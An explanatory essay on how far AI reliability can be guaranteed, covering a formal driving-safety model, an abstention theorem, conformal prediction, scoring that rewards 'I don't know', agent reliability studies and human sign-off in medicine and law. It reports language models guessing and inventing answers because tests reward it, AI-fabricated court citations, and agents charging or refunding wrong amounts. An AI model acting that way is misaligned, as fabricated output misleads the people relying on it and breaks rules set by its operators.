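Engineers working on self-driving cars took the unusual step of putting a legal idea into the specification. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, who worked at the driving-technology company Mobileye, argued in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) that road testing alone would take an impractical number of miles to show that a car was safe enough, so they looked for a property they could prove.

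No proof can guarantee that a car will never crash, because a driver surrounded by vehicles on a busy motorway can do nothing if one of them swerves. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set out to prove instead that a car would never cause a crash, which required a mathematical definition of causing one. They based it on the duty of care, the legal duty to take reasonable care not to harm others. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, expresses five rules of ordinary driving mathematically: do not hit someone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on your right of way, take care where you cannot see far, and avoid a crash whenever you can do so without causing another.

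For the rule about hitting someone from behind, they define a safe following distance. They assume that the front car suddenly brakes hard, while the rear car goes on accelerating until its driver or computer responds and then brakes only moderately. The safe distance is

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

or zero if that comes out negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, and a is its greatest acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at b_min or harder, and the front car brakes at b_max at most. The opening two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it responds, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the braking distance of the front car.

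If two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of at least 4 and at most 8 m/s², the following distance is 10 + 0.25 + 55.125 − 25, or about 40 metres. At that speed, a car covers 40 metres in two seconds, the gap that many driving instructors recommend.

While the gap is larger than d, the rear car may drive freely. Once the gap falls below d, the car has half a second to respond, and must then brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. A gap of d is just long enough for the worst case that the formula allows, so the cars cannot collide. The same reasoning applies each time the gap becomes unsafe, on a journey of any length. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a computer-checked version of this proof for cars travelling in line, using KeYmaera X, a prover for systems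 that mix computer decisions with continuous motion.

The same definitions can be used to determine blame. If every car responds properly, no cars collide, so after any collision at least one car must have broken a rule, and under the model any car that did is responsible. A car is not responsible for hitting a pedestrian who steps out against a red light when the car is already too close to stop, but if it still has a safe distance, it must brake, even though its own light is green.

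The result depends heavily on the numbers assumed. Suppose the front car can brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8. It then stops in 20 metres rather than 25, and the rear car needs a gap of 45 metres. A rear car that kept the approved 40 metres could hit it without breaking any rule. To be safe however hard the front car brakes, the rear car would have to treat it as already stationary and stay 65 metres back, which would make normal traffic impossible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the figures, so regulators would decide in advance which crashes are the rear car's fault.

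This proof doesn't cover sensor errors, because it assumes that the car knows where everything is and how fast it is moving. If the sensors report a gap of 45 metres when the real one is 35, the car can follow every rule and still crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deal with sensing separately, using overlapping sensors and a statistical argument, so the car as a whole has at best a statistical guarantee. The proof also assumes that the brakes work and that the road is dry enough for the chosen figures.

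Courts may not define fault as the model does. Read literally, the rules forbid the front car to brake harder than b_max while the car behind is too close. A driver who braked at 10 m/s² because a child had run into the road would therefore be to blame for the collision behind, and few courts seem likely to agree. Courts also often divide fault between drivers in proportions that the model has no formula for. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that the model's line between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts, so it might have to differ between countries. The definition also comes from a company that sells driving systems and stands to gain if its cars are blameless by definition. That is no reason to reject the model, which at least defines fault precisely enough for people to argue with, but judges have no duty to adopt it.

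### Why an accurate, trusted system must sometimes abstain

Even with perfect specifications, there are limits to what a system can promise. Panigrahy and Sharan (2026), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, a paper they first released in 2025, prove that no system can have all three of the properties in their title. Everything turns on how they define them:

- A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer. It may reply "don't know".
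- A group of people trust a system if they assume that it is accurate.
- A system reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving every problem that a human can provably solve.

The proof adapts results by Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing. Suppose a system A checks whether computer programs always finish, and assume for simplicity that A itself always finishes. A programmer writes a program G that runs A on G's own code. If A outputs that G finishes, G loops forever. If A outputs anything else, G stops immediately.

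If A is accurate, it cannot answer that G finishes, because G would then run forever, or that G runs forever, because G would then stop. It has to output "don't know", and in that case G stops. Anyone who trusts A can follow this argument and conclude that G finishes, so they can solve a problem that A cannot. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to planning, to finding routes through a network and to checking whether a program will ever do something harmful. They also extend it to systems that give probabilities. If such a system always finishes and its estimates are always within 0.25 of the true probability, there is a program that stops with probability at least 0.99 but for which the system cannot give an estimate.

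The theorem does not rule out a guarantee that a system will never be wrong, because the system in it never makes a mistake and fails only by declining to answer. It also does not show how often the system would have to decline. The problem in the proof, G, is built specifically to defeat that system. A developer could extend the system to handle G, but a programmer could then write a new G for the extended version.

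The theorem does not show that people reason better than machines, and Panigrahy and Sharan say that this was not their aim. The people in the proof can conclude that G finishes only by assuming that A is accurate, and their argument fails if A is inaccurate. No individual human meets the definition of human-level reasoning, since it requires a chance of solving everything that any person can prove. Unlike the input in the proof, a referral letter does not contain the code of the system that reads it. Most hospitals would also gladly use a system whose only fault was that it sometimes passed a case to a nurse.

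## What a statistical guarantee can promise

When nobody can define a correct answer precisely enough for a proof, a developer can still test the system on many cases, have experts grade the answers, and promise an error rate. That promise can be stronger when there are more test cases and when they more closely resemble the ones the system will handle in use.

### How many tests a promise needs

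Suppose a system answers n test cases without a mistake. Its true error rate, p, may still be above zero, because the system may have been lucky. If the cases are independent, the chance of n correct answers in a row is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians commonly rule out any value of p that would make such a clean run less than 5 per cent likely. The largest value they cannot rule out satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, or n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

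For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This result is called the rule of three. After n cases without an error, one can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 3/n.

A promise of fewer than 1 error in 1,000 therefore needs about 3,000 cases without an error, and a promise of fewer than 1 in a million needs about 3 million. The invented hospital receives 100,000 referrals a year, so it would take 30 years to collect 3 million cases, and doctors would have to check every one. Testing the limit in ARIA's first plan, about one harmful error in a billion referrals, would take 30,000 years. By the same rule, a million miles of driving without a failure supports only a promise of fewer than three failures per million miles, at 95 per cent confidence. A car that failed once per million miles on average would still have a 37 per cent chance of covering that distance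 without failing.

Even one error in 3,000 cases weakens the promise, because the developer can then claim only that the system errs less than about 1.6 times in 1,000. The developer could fix the mistake and rerun the same cases, but a clean result would then mean little, because the fix was aimed at those cases. A clean result can also come from luck when many companies run tests. If 20 developers each tested a system whose true error rate was one in 1,000, about one of them would get a clean run of 3,000 cases and could advertise it.

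### Conformal prediction

Testing measures the error rate a system happens to have. Conformal prediction lets the developer choose the error rate in advance, and the system meets it by giving several possible answers when it is unsure. Suppose a system reads a patient's notes and gives each possible diagnosis a probability, and the developer wants the right diagnosis to be on the system's list 95 per cent of the time:

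1. The developer collects 999 cases that played no part in training and whose correct diagnosis is known. These are the calibration cases.
2. Each case gets a score for how badly the system did on it. A simple score is 1 minus the probability that the system gave to the correct diagnosis.
3. The developer sorts the scores and takes the 950th smallest as the threshold. The general rule for N cases and an error target α is to take number (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and here that is 1,000 × 0.95.
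4. For a new patient, the system lists every diagnosis whose score would be at or below the threshold. If the threshold is 0.9, it lists every diagnosis to which it gives a probability of at least 10 per cent.

The method assumes that the new patient's score comes from the same source as the 999 old ones. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it has a 95 per cent chance of being among the 950 smallest. If it is, it falls within the threshold and the correct diagnosis is on the list.

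The guarantee holds even for a poor system, but such a system needs longer lists to meet the same target, and a doctor learns little from a list of ten diagnoses. Stricter targets also need more data. For a target of 1 error in 1,000, the developer needs at least 999 calibration cases. With fewer, the cutoff would fall beyond the end of the sorted list of scores, and the system would have to list every diagnosis. The 95 per cent is an average over the calibration sets the developer might have collected. With one particular set of 999 cases, the true coverage, meaning the share of cases in which the list includes the correct diagnosis, will usually be between about 93.5 and 96.5 per cent.

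### Deleting the risky claims

A language model writes free text, so it cannot list every possible answer. Researchers have therefore adapted the method to delete doubtful claims. A program splits the model's answer into separate claims and gives each a risk score, for instance by checking how often the model repeats the claim when asked again. The program deletes every claim that scores above a cut-off. The developer sets this cut-off using calibration answers that people or another AI have fact-checked, so that only a chosen share of them, such as 5 per cent, would still contain a false claim after the deletions. With that target, about 95 per cent of new answers should contain only true claims after the same process.

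Deleting enough claims to keep such a promise can leave very little of the answer. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) tested the method on long answers about subjects such as cities, films and inventions. They set a modest target, allowing one answer in five to contain a false claim. With Google's Gemma 3, a small model, the standard method met the target on average, but it also removed 81 per cent of the true claims.

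Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng (2026), in *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality*, studied methods for deleting risky claims from solutions to 202 competition mathematics problems. The solutions averaged about 7.3 claims, and deleting a claim meant also deleting any that depended on it. When the target was for 97 per cent of solutions to be free of mistakes after deletion, an earlier method kept 0.73 claims per problem. The researchers trained a better risk score, which kept 1.76 claims and came within half a percentage point of the target. At targets of 98 and 99 per cent, their method deleted everything. Before any deletion, 81 per cent of the solutions contained no mistakes, so a developer satisfied with 80 per cent could have kept every claim.

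The deletions can look unreasonable in a single case. In one solution, all 12 claims were correct, but the earlier method deleted them all because the solution used a valid technique that the model rarely chose when asked again. Filtering with the trained score kept nine of them. This suggests that a better risk score can save much of an answer. A stronger model should also make fewer false claims for the program to remove.

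Another approach is to check the reasoning as the model writes it. In *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) stop the model once the risk score of its reasoning so far passes the threshold. They report that on one set of questions the earlier method kept an average of 17 per cent of the reasoning steps, and often none. They also offer the opposite guarantee, that the output will include every true claim, along with some false ones. That might suit a doctor looking for possible diagnoses, but probably not a patient reading the answer alone.

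### An average can hide a bad group

A guarantee of 95 per cent coverage is normally an average over all cases. If a system covers 99 per cent of the easy cases, which make up 90 per cent of the total, and only 59 per cent of the hard ones, the overall figure is 0.9 × 99 + 0.1 × 59 = 95 per cent. The developer has kept its promise, although patients with hard cases face an error rate of 41 per cent.

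Real tests show the same pattern. Ye, Pan and Li (2026), in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, had a model write several answers to each school mathematics problem in a set, and aimed to keep at least one correct answer for 95 per cent of the problems. The standard method achieved 95.1 per cent overall but 79.9 per cent in the lowest-scoring of five difficulty groups. A method that adjusts the threshold to each problem's apparent difficulty raised that group to about 88.5 per cent, still short of the target. In the tests by Rubashevskii and colleagues, the standard method with Gemma 3 reached its 80 per cent target overall, with 88 per cent for films and 65 per cent for artworks. Adjusting the threshold to each question brought every subject to between 77 and 82 per cent.

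An average accuracy figure can mislead a hospital. If only 5 per cent of referrals are urgent, a program that marked every referral as routine would be right 95 per cent of the time. The hospital can prevent this by setting a separate target for urgent cases. A subtler problem arises when the system may answer "urgent", "routine" or both, because a referral that gets both answers cannot count as an error. If half of all referrals get both answers and the system errs on five in every 100, all five errors fall among the 50 with a single answer, so one in ten of those is wrong.

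The hospital could calibrate the system separately for each group it cares about, such as older patients or people with diabetes. Each group then needs its own calibration cases, and a patient may belong to several groups. If the hospital keeps dividing patients by age, illness, medication and history, some groups will soon have only one member.

No method can guarantee coverage for each individual patient without strong assumptions. Some kinds of patient are so rare that the 999 calibration cases almost certainly include none. The calibration data would look the same whether the system always diagnosed such patients correctly or never did. To guarantee 95 per cent coverage for them either way, the system would have to list nearly every possible diagnosis. Every patient, if described in enough detail, is of a kind the hospital has never seen, so the system would have to do this for everyone.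 Ye and colleagues cite earlier work showing that exact coverage for each case is impossible with finite data unless further assumptions are made. A developer might assume, for example, that similar patients have similar error rates. That is often reasonable, but the data cannot fully confirm it, and it is least certain for unusual patients.

### When the cases change

Conformal prediction also assumes that calibration cases and new cases come from the same source, so that nobody could tell them apart by their order. A hospital's cases rarely stay that stable. A new clinic may start sending referrals, a disease may spread, or doctors may begin writing their letters with AI. In the example with easy and hard cases, if the hard cases rise from 10 to 30 per cent of the total, coverage falls from 95 to 87 per cent, even though the system has not changed.

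Staff can cause the same shift by using the system selectively. If doctors decide the easy cases themselves and consult the system only about hard ones, they will get 59 per cent coverage from a product with a valid 95 per cent guarantee. The hospital can recalibrate, but it needs fresh cases with known answers, and in medicine those answers may take months to emerge. It also needs to recalibrate when the developer updates the system, because the old scores came from the previous version.

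### What the harmed patient gets

A hospital choosing a system for 100,000 referrals has good reason to care about averages, but they are less useful to a patient, who has only one referral. In June 2026 an article from the barristers' chambers No5 made the same complaint about legal work, arguing that averages do not tell a lawyer "whether this output, on this question, right now, is sound". It added that an answer can cite only real cases and still misread them, and that clients pay for reasoning that someone can explain and defend.

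Like a system's error rate, a doctor's past record does not settle whether today's diagnosis is right. But a patient can ask the doctor for reasons, and an expert can compare those reasons with accepted practice. With only an error rate, an expert has nothing to examine in the individual case.

A statistical guarantee can be hard for a patient to use. If the developer promises an error rate of at most 5 per cent, one wrong answer does not show that the developer broke the promise. Someone would have to review many cases. In 200 cases, a 5 per cent error rate would mean about 10 errors. Twenty would be strong evidence of a broken promise, because a system that met the promise would make that many errors well under 1 per cent of the time. The hospital has 200 cases to review and the patient does not, so a warranty that pays out when the error rate exceeds the promised level would help the hospital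 more directly than the patient.

### Paying a system to say "I don't know"

A system can avoid some errors by declining to answer, but developers have often trained and tested language models in ways that discourage this. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare the models to students taking an exam. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. The researchers, most of whom work at OpenAI, reviewed ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. When they asked an open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

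They propose telling the model a confidence threshold, t, and scoring it accordingly. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model that has probability p of being right can expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering. This is above zero only when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 50 per cent a mistake costs 1 point, at 75 per cent it costs 3, and at 90 per cent it costs 9.

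Suppose a model can reliably answer 60 out of 100 questions and has a 30 per cent chance of guessing each of the others correctly. On an ordinary test, it scores 60 if it abstains on the other 40 and about 72 if it guesses. With a threshold of 90 per cent, each wrong answer loses 9 points, so abstaining still scores 60 but guessing scores about 72 − 28 × 9, or −180.

The same formula can help a deployer set the threshold. If a missed urgent case costs the hospital's patients $50,000, and each correct automatic decision saves $50 of staff time, a mistake costs 1,000 times what a correct answer saves. The system should then answer only when it is at least 99.9 per cent sure, and leave the rest to a nurse. This calculation leaves out the nurse's own mistakes, so a realistic threshold would be somewhat lower. Kalai and colleagues think it is impractical to include real harms in general tests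 because the harms differ between uses, but a hospital only has to consider its own use.

A penalty for wrong answers can reward a model for abstaining, but as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out, it does not ensure that the model can estimate its chance of being right. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, tested such penalties on four leading models. Moon (2026) reports in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that the models abstained more as the confidence threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75 and 90 per cent, all four scored worse than a program that always abstained would have.

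Smaller models' abstention rates depended on the wording of the instructions rather than the threshold they were given. Moon tested 12 versions of four open models on factual questions. At a threshold of 75 per cent, telling them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20 to 91 per cent. With that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 per cent should have increased abstention, but the rate fell by less than one percentage point. A buyer who saw only that a product often declined to answer could easily assume it was careful.

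Moon also tried using a separate program to decide which answers to let through. The program used the model's own assessment of each answer to estimate the chance that it was right, and let through only answers above the threshold. This guarantees that fewer answers get through as the threshold rises. But when the program was calibrated on one set of questions and tested on another, it did worse at the 75 per cent threshold than giving the model the option to answer "I abstain". Training may work better. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports some success in teaching models to follow a stated confidence target without an outside program.

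A deployer can also use the penalty to compare finished products without mentioning it in the prompt. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) does this with products that look up documents before answering. It deducts 4 points for a mistake, so answering is worthwhile only above 80 per cent confidence. Such a test measures how a product behaves with ordinary customers, who do not state a scoring rule before asking a question.

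### Errors over many steps

Small error rates add up when a system works through a long problem. If each step is right 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, and every step must be right, a chain of 100 steps succeeds only about 37 per cent of the time. *Artificial Expert Intelligence through PAC-reasoning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shashua and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to control this accumulation of errors. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a term from machine learning theory for a result that is very likely to have a low error rate.

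In PAC reasoning, the system breaks a problem into steps and proposes several ways to carry out each one. It tries each proposal on sampled cases and keeps only those that pass every time. With M proposals, it needs about ln(M/δ)/ε cases to ensure, with probability at least 1 − δ, that every surviving proposal has an error rate of at most ε. With one proposal and δ at 5 per cent, this is 3/ε, which is the rule of three again. With 100 proposals it is 7.6/ε, because at least one bad proposal is more likely to pass by luck when there are many of them. If the system cannot find a chain of steps that passes, it answers "I don't know".

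A longer chain requires more sampled cases, because each step must have a smaller share of the permitted errors. For up to ten steps, 100 proposals at each, and a total error rate of 1 per cent, one of the paper's theorems requires about 20,000 sampled cases. That may be practical when a computer is sorting numbers, but it would be unworkable if each case needed a doctor.

The method also needs a reliable way to check each step's output, and another to confirm that the steps together solve the original problem. For many programming tasks, a slow but simple program can supply the correct outputs. Nobody has an equivalent for a diagnosis, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that poorly understood subjects pose a difficulty. Their paper contains proofs but no experiments, so it is best read as a plan for problems whose parts are easy to check.

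### Whether AI agents have become more reliable

AI agents face the problem of long chains because their tasks often take many steps. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents worked on 165 general tasks, such as finding information on the web and handling files, and on 26 simulated customer-service tasks for an airline. The researchers dropped 24 of the airline test's original 50 tasks because earlier work had found errors in them.

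They ran each task five times under the same conditions, then reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made some of the agents' tools fail. Twelve measures covered four qualities:

- consistency, or whether repeated runs turned out the same way
- robustness, or how well the agent coped with the changes
- predictability, or whether its stated confidence matched its success
- safety, or how often it broke rules and how much harm that could do.

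Over the 24 months, the models became substantially more accurate, but their overall reliability score, which excludes safety, improved only a little. The reliability gains were moderate on the airline tasks and barely visible on the general ones. Agents often failed at a task they had completed on another run. Most handled tool failures well, but some did noticeably worse when the researchers simply reworded a request. A test that uses only one wording may therefore be a poor guide to how an agent will treat real customers.

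Stated confidence matched the actual success rate more closely in recent models than in earlier ones. On the general tasks, however, the models had not become better at identifying which of their own attempts had failed, which a system must do to abstain on the right cases. The newest models broke fewer rules on the airline tasks, where the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of the overall score because an average could hide rare but severe failures.

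One of the study's measures makes progress look slower than many users would think fair. It scores the consistency of results as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds. An agent that always fails at a task gets a perfect 1. If a new version succeeds in four runs out of five, the score drops to 0.36, although nearly everyone would prefer that version. Consistency is only part of the overall score, and this problem does not affect the unequal results on rewording. The study also used just two sets of tasks and one way of setting up the agents for each, so the existence of a gap between accuracy and reliability is more certain than its size.

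The gap matters more when nobody checks the agent's output. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that completes 90 per cent of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but would be unacceptable in a job where its output takes effect unchecked.

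## Keeping a human answerable for the machine's output

Most deployers deal with unreliable output by requiring human sign-off. The system proposes a diagnosis, a prescription or a draft, and a licensed professional checks it, approves it and answers for the result. This arrangement requires no guarantee from the developer.

Supporters of sign-off point out that it leaves existing law unchanged. A court can ask whether the doctor or lawyer met the standard of care, whatever tool they used. An injured patient knows whom to sue, and the professional usually has insurance already. The professional also applies judgement to the individual case, and may notice something that neither the specification nor the test data covered.

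An imperfect reviewer can still be worth paying. In the invented hospital, a nurse who spent one minute on each of the 100,000 referrals would need about 1,700 hours a year, roughly one full-time job. If the nurse caught only 40 of the 100 urgent cases the system missed, patients would avoid $2 million in losses.

A large Swedish trial, MASAI, shows that combining AI with human review can work well. An AI system sorted the mammograms of about 53,000 women by risk and marked suspicious areas, and at least one radiologist still read every image. In results from 2025, radiologists found 29 per cent more cancers in this group than in a group whose images two radiologists read without AI, and they did 44 per cent fewer readings.

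### Whether reviewers catch the system's mistakes

A good average result does not show that the reviewer catches the system's errors. People tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when the evidence in front of them contradicts it, which psychologists call automation bias.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced group's accuracy fell from 82 to 46 per cent, so wrong suggestions led even them to make many more mistakes.

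Training people to use AI does not remove the problem. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues randomly divided 44 doctors who had each taken a 20-hour course on AI into two groups. Both groups diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. The group that received sound advice throughout averaged 85 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, while the group whose advice contained planted errors in three of the cases averaged 73 per cent.

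These experiments probably make review look more effective than it is in daily work, because the errors were so frequent. The hospital's nurse would see one missed urgent case in every 1,000 referrals, and people tend to overlook rare things they are searching for. Reviewers may also fall out of practice. In a 2025 study of four Polish centres, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28 per cent of colonoscopies before their centres introduced it and 22 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed to the drop.

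*Explainability matters* (Wei, Verona and colleagues, 2025) cites radiology research in which doctors kept the most independence when they read the image before seeing the machine's output. A deployer that wants human review to be a real check can use this order, but it loses most of the time the system was supposed to save.

### Lawyers and invented citations

Courts provide the most public record of human sign-off failing. A lawyer who signs a filing in a US federal court certifies that it rests on reasonable inquiry. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) explains that the signer is responsible for the content regardless of which tool drafted it. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers filed a brief citing six judicial opinions that ChatGPT had made up. They vouched for the opinions after the court questioned the citations, and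 the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty.

Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions that found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI invented. It held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the people involved were representing themselves. They therefore had no law licence to lose. Lee (2026) maintains a separate British list, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, which had reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases by late October.

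Penalties for lawyers are usually modest. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 587 American entries involving lawyers in Charlotin's database on 12 October 2026. Only 158 listed a sum of money, and 116 recorded a professional sanction. The sums, which include the other side's legal fees as well as fines, had a median of $3,000 and a maximum of $110,204.

Courts punish evasion more heavily than the original mistake. A federal appeals court that fined a lawyer $2,500 in February 2026 wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. In June, another ordered two lawyers to pay $2,500 each, suspended them from practising before it for six months, and suggested that early disclosure might have helped them. A New York lawyer lost a case as a sanction for false citations and then had to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered them, according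 to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. A Canadian lawyer had to pay the professional regulator $31,150 in costs, a national record according to an expert quoted in Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026).

The case counts show little sign of deterrence. Vaquill counted 14 American cases involving lawyers in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026, long after *Mata* had made the danger well known. Lawyers were also using AI far more, so the error rate per AI-assisted filing may have fallen, but nobody knows how many such filings there are.

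The number of cases per quarter may be falling. Robert reports 462 cases worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools, not the sanctions.

Part of that fall may disappear as Charlotin finds more cases from the latest quarters. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 in late December 2025. If Robert's quarterly figures are grouped by decision date, the database now holds 944 cases from before 2026, a third more than it did then.

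Less obvious mistakes may also be going unnoticed. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who filed false quotations attributed to real cases and, when told of them, only removed the quotation marks. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. The court fined him $2,500 but did not penalize the firm.

Human sign-off should work well for legal citations, because anyone can look up a case in minutes and an opponent has every reason to do so. Yet in one Georgia case in Charlotin's database, the invented citations involved both a prosecutor and the trial judge, and the state's supreme court threw out the judge's order. A doctor approving a diagnosis has nothing so simple to look up and no opponent who will soon check it.

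### How jurors judge doctors who use AI

American doctors have to meet the standard of care whatever an AI recommends. *Artificial Intelligence and Liability in Medicine* finds few cases about AI, but notes that courts have seldom excused doctors because the medical literature they relied on was faulty or an equipment maker made a mistake. Researchers have therefore used mock jurors to find out how a malpractice trial involving AI might go.

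Bernstein and colleagues (2025) had more than 1,300 people read about a patient suing a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. Some read that an AI had also missed it, some that an AI had found it, and some read nothing about AI.

| Share siding with the patient | AI found it | AI also missed it | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 73% | 50% | 56% |
| Lung cancer | 79% | 64% | 65% |

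Rejecting an AI's correct warning clearly hurt the radiologist. When the AI made the same mistake as the radiologist, it gave little protection compared with using no AI, since the differences of six points and one point could easily be due to chance.

Fewer participants sided with the patient when told how often the AI was wrong, most clearly in the brain-bleed case. A juror who learns that many of an AI's alarms are false can more easily understand why a radiologist dismissed one. A developer's published error rate may therefore help the doctor in court.

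An earlier experiment by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) varied the treatment an AI recommended. Its 2,000 participants judged doctors more favourably for accepting advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. When the AI recommended an unusual treatment, rejecting the advice gave doctors no similar protection. Participants in both studies read short summaries on their own, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with one another, so the direction of these effects is more trustworthy than their size.

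### When agreeing with the machine is safer

Wei and colleagues use a simple model to show how liability could discourage doctors from thinking for themselves. Suppose a system gives a diagnosis without reasons and is right with probability p. A doctor who rejects a correct diagnosis bears the full liability, L. A doctor who accepts a wrong one can partly blame the manufacturer, and so bears only a share s of L. The expected costs are

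accepting: (1 − p) × s × L
rejecting: p × L

Accepting costs the doctor less on average whenever p is greater than s/(1 + s). This threshold is one third if the doctor would bear half the liability for a shared mistake. Even if the doctor would bear all of it, accepting costs less as long as the system is right more than half the time. The model assumes that the doctor has no opinion about the particular case, which is rarely true, but it shows why a doctor with mild doubts might keep quiet.

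Wei and colleagues then suppose that the system explains itself as well as a colleague would. The doctor could now have spotted the error, so the doctor bears the full liability for accepting it. Whether checking pays depends on the doctor's diligence, k, and on the quality of the explanation, E, both on a scale from 0 to 1. In the model, the doctor catches a share kpE of the system's errors and wrongly overrides a share (1 − k)(1 − pE) of its correct answers. Checking beats automatic agreement when

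k > (1 − pE) / [(1 − p)E + 1 − pE]

For a system that is right 70 per cent of the time, a doctor needs a diligence of 0.5 for independent judgement to be worthwhile if the explanations are perfect, and about 0.81 if they are half as good. Better explanations therefore make independent judgement worthwhile for more doctors. They also move liability from the manufacturer to the doctor, except where an explanation misrepresents how the system reached its answer. Wei and colleagues conclude that once a product is accurate enough for certification, its manufacturer has more to gain from explanations than from further accuracy.

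The payoffs are hypothetical, and the model assumes that explanations help doctors find errors. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption with 457 American clinicians, who diagnosed written cases of respiratory failure. Advice from a deliberately biased AI lowered their accuracy from 73 to 62 per cent. When the AI also showed which parts of the X-ray it had relied on, their accuracy was 64 per cent, an improvement small enough to be chance. Written reasons from a newer AI might work better. But if doctors cannot use an explanation in practice and a court still treats it as fair warning, the court will shift liability without making patients safer.

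### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the nearest human operator who is blamed when a system errs, despite having had little control over what it did. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots mishandled an aeroplane they had rarely had to fly by hand at that altitude. Public accounts concentrated on the pilots' errors. Elish acknowledges those errors but argues that the automation had left the pilots out of practice and then returned control to them at the worst moment.

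Describing the London patient's false diabetes entry as a one-off human error fits the same pattern. Scientific American's opinion article *Who Is Liable When AI Kills?* gives the example of an AI that misses a swelling at the back of the eye and an emergency doctor who approves the result, though the doctor could hardly have seen the swelling without a specialist's examination. In 2026 the Medical Protection Society, which defends British doctors against claims, called for AI vendors to share liability. The Society would benefit from paying less, but that doesn't make its request unreasonable.

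The idea fits lawyers less well, because someone who files an invented case could have looked it up and had full authority to leave it out. A Delaware case is harder. A local lawyer received a brief from two colleagues at the last minute, and it turned out to contain AI-generated citations. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, the judge found that all three had broken professional rules, but issued $3,000 sanctions against only the two colleagues. Blaming a reviewer is fair only if the reviewer had the time, information and authority to stop the mistake. If a deployer expects one nurse to approve 480 referrals a day, the nurse doesn't have time to check each one properly and mainly serves as someone to blame.

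### Loosening review in Utah

Reviewing every case also costs money, so deployers want to stop once a system has proved reliable. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax state rules for a limited time to test this. In October 2026, Nolla Health began using AI in Utah to diagnose mild acne and prescribe from a short list of creams and gels. Becker's Hospital Review reported that a physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review the decisions after they are made, and after that they check a weekly sample.

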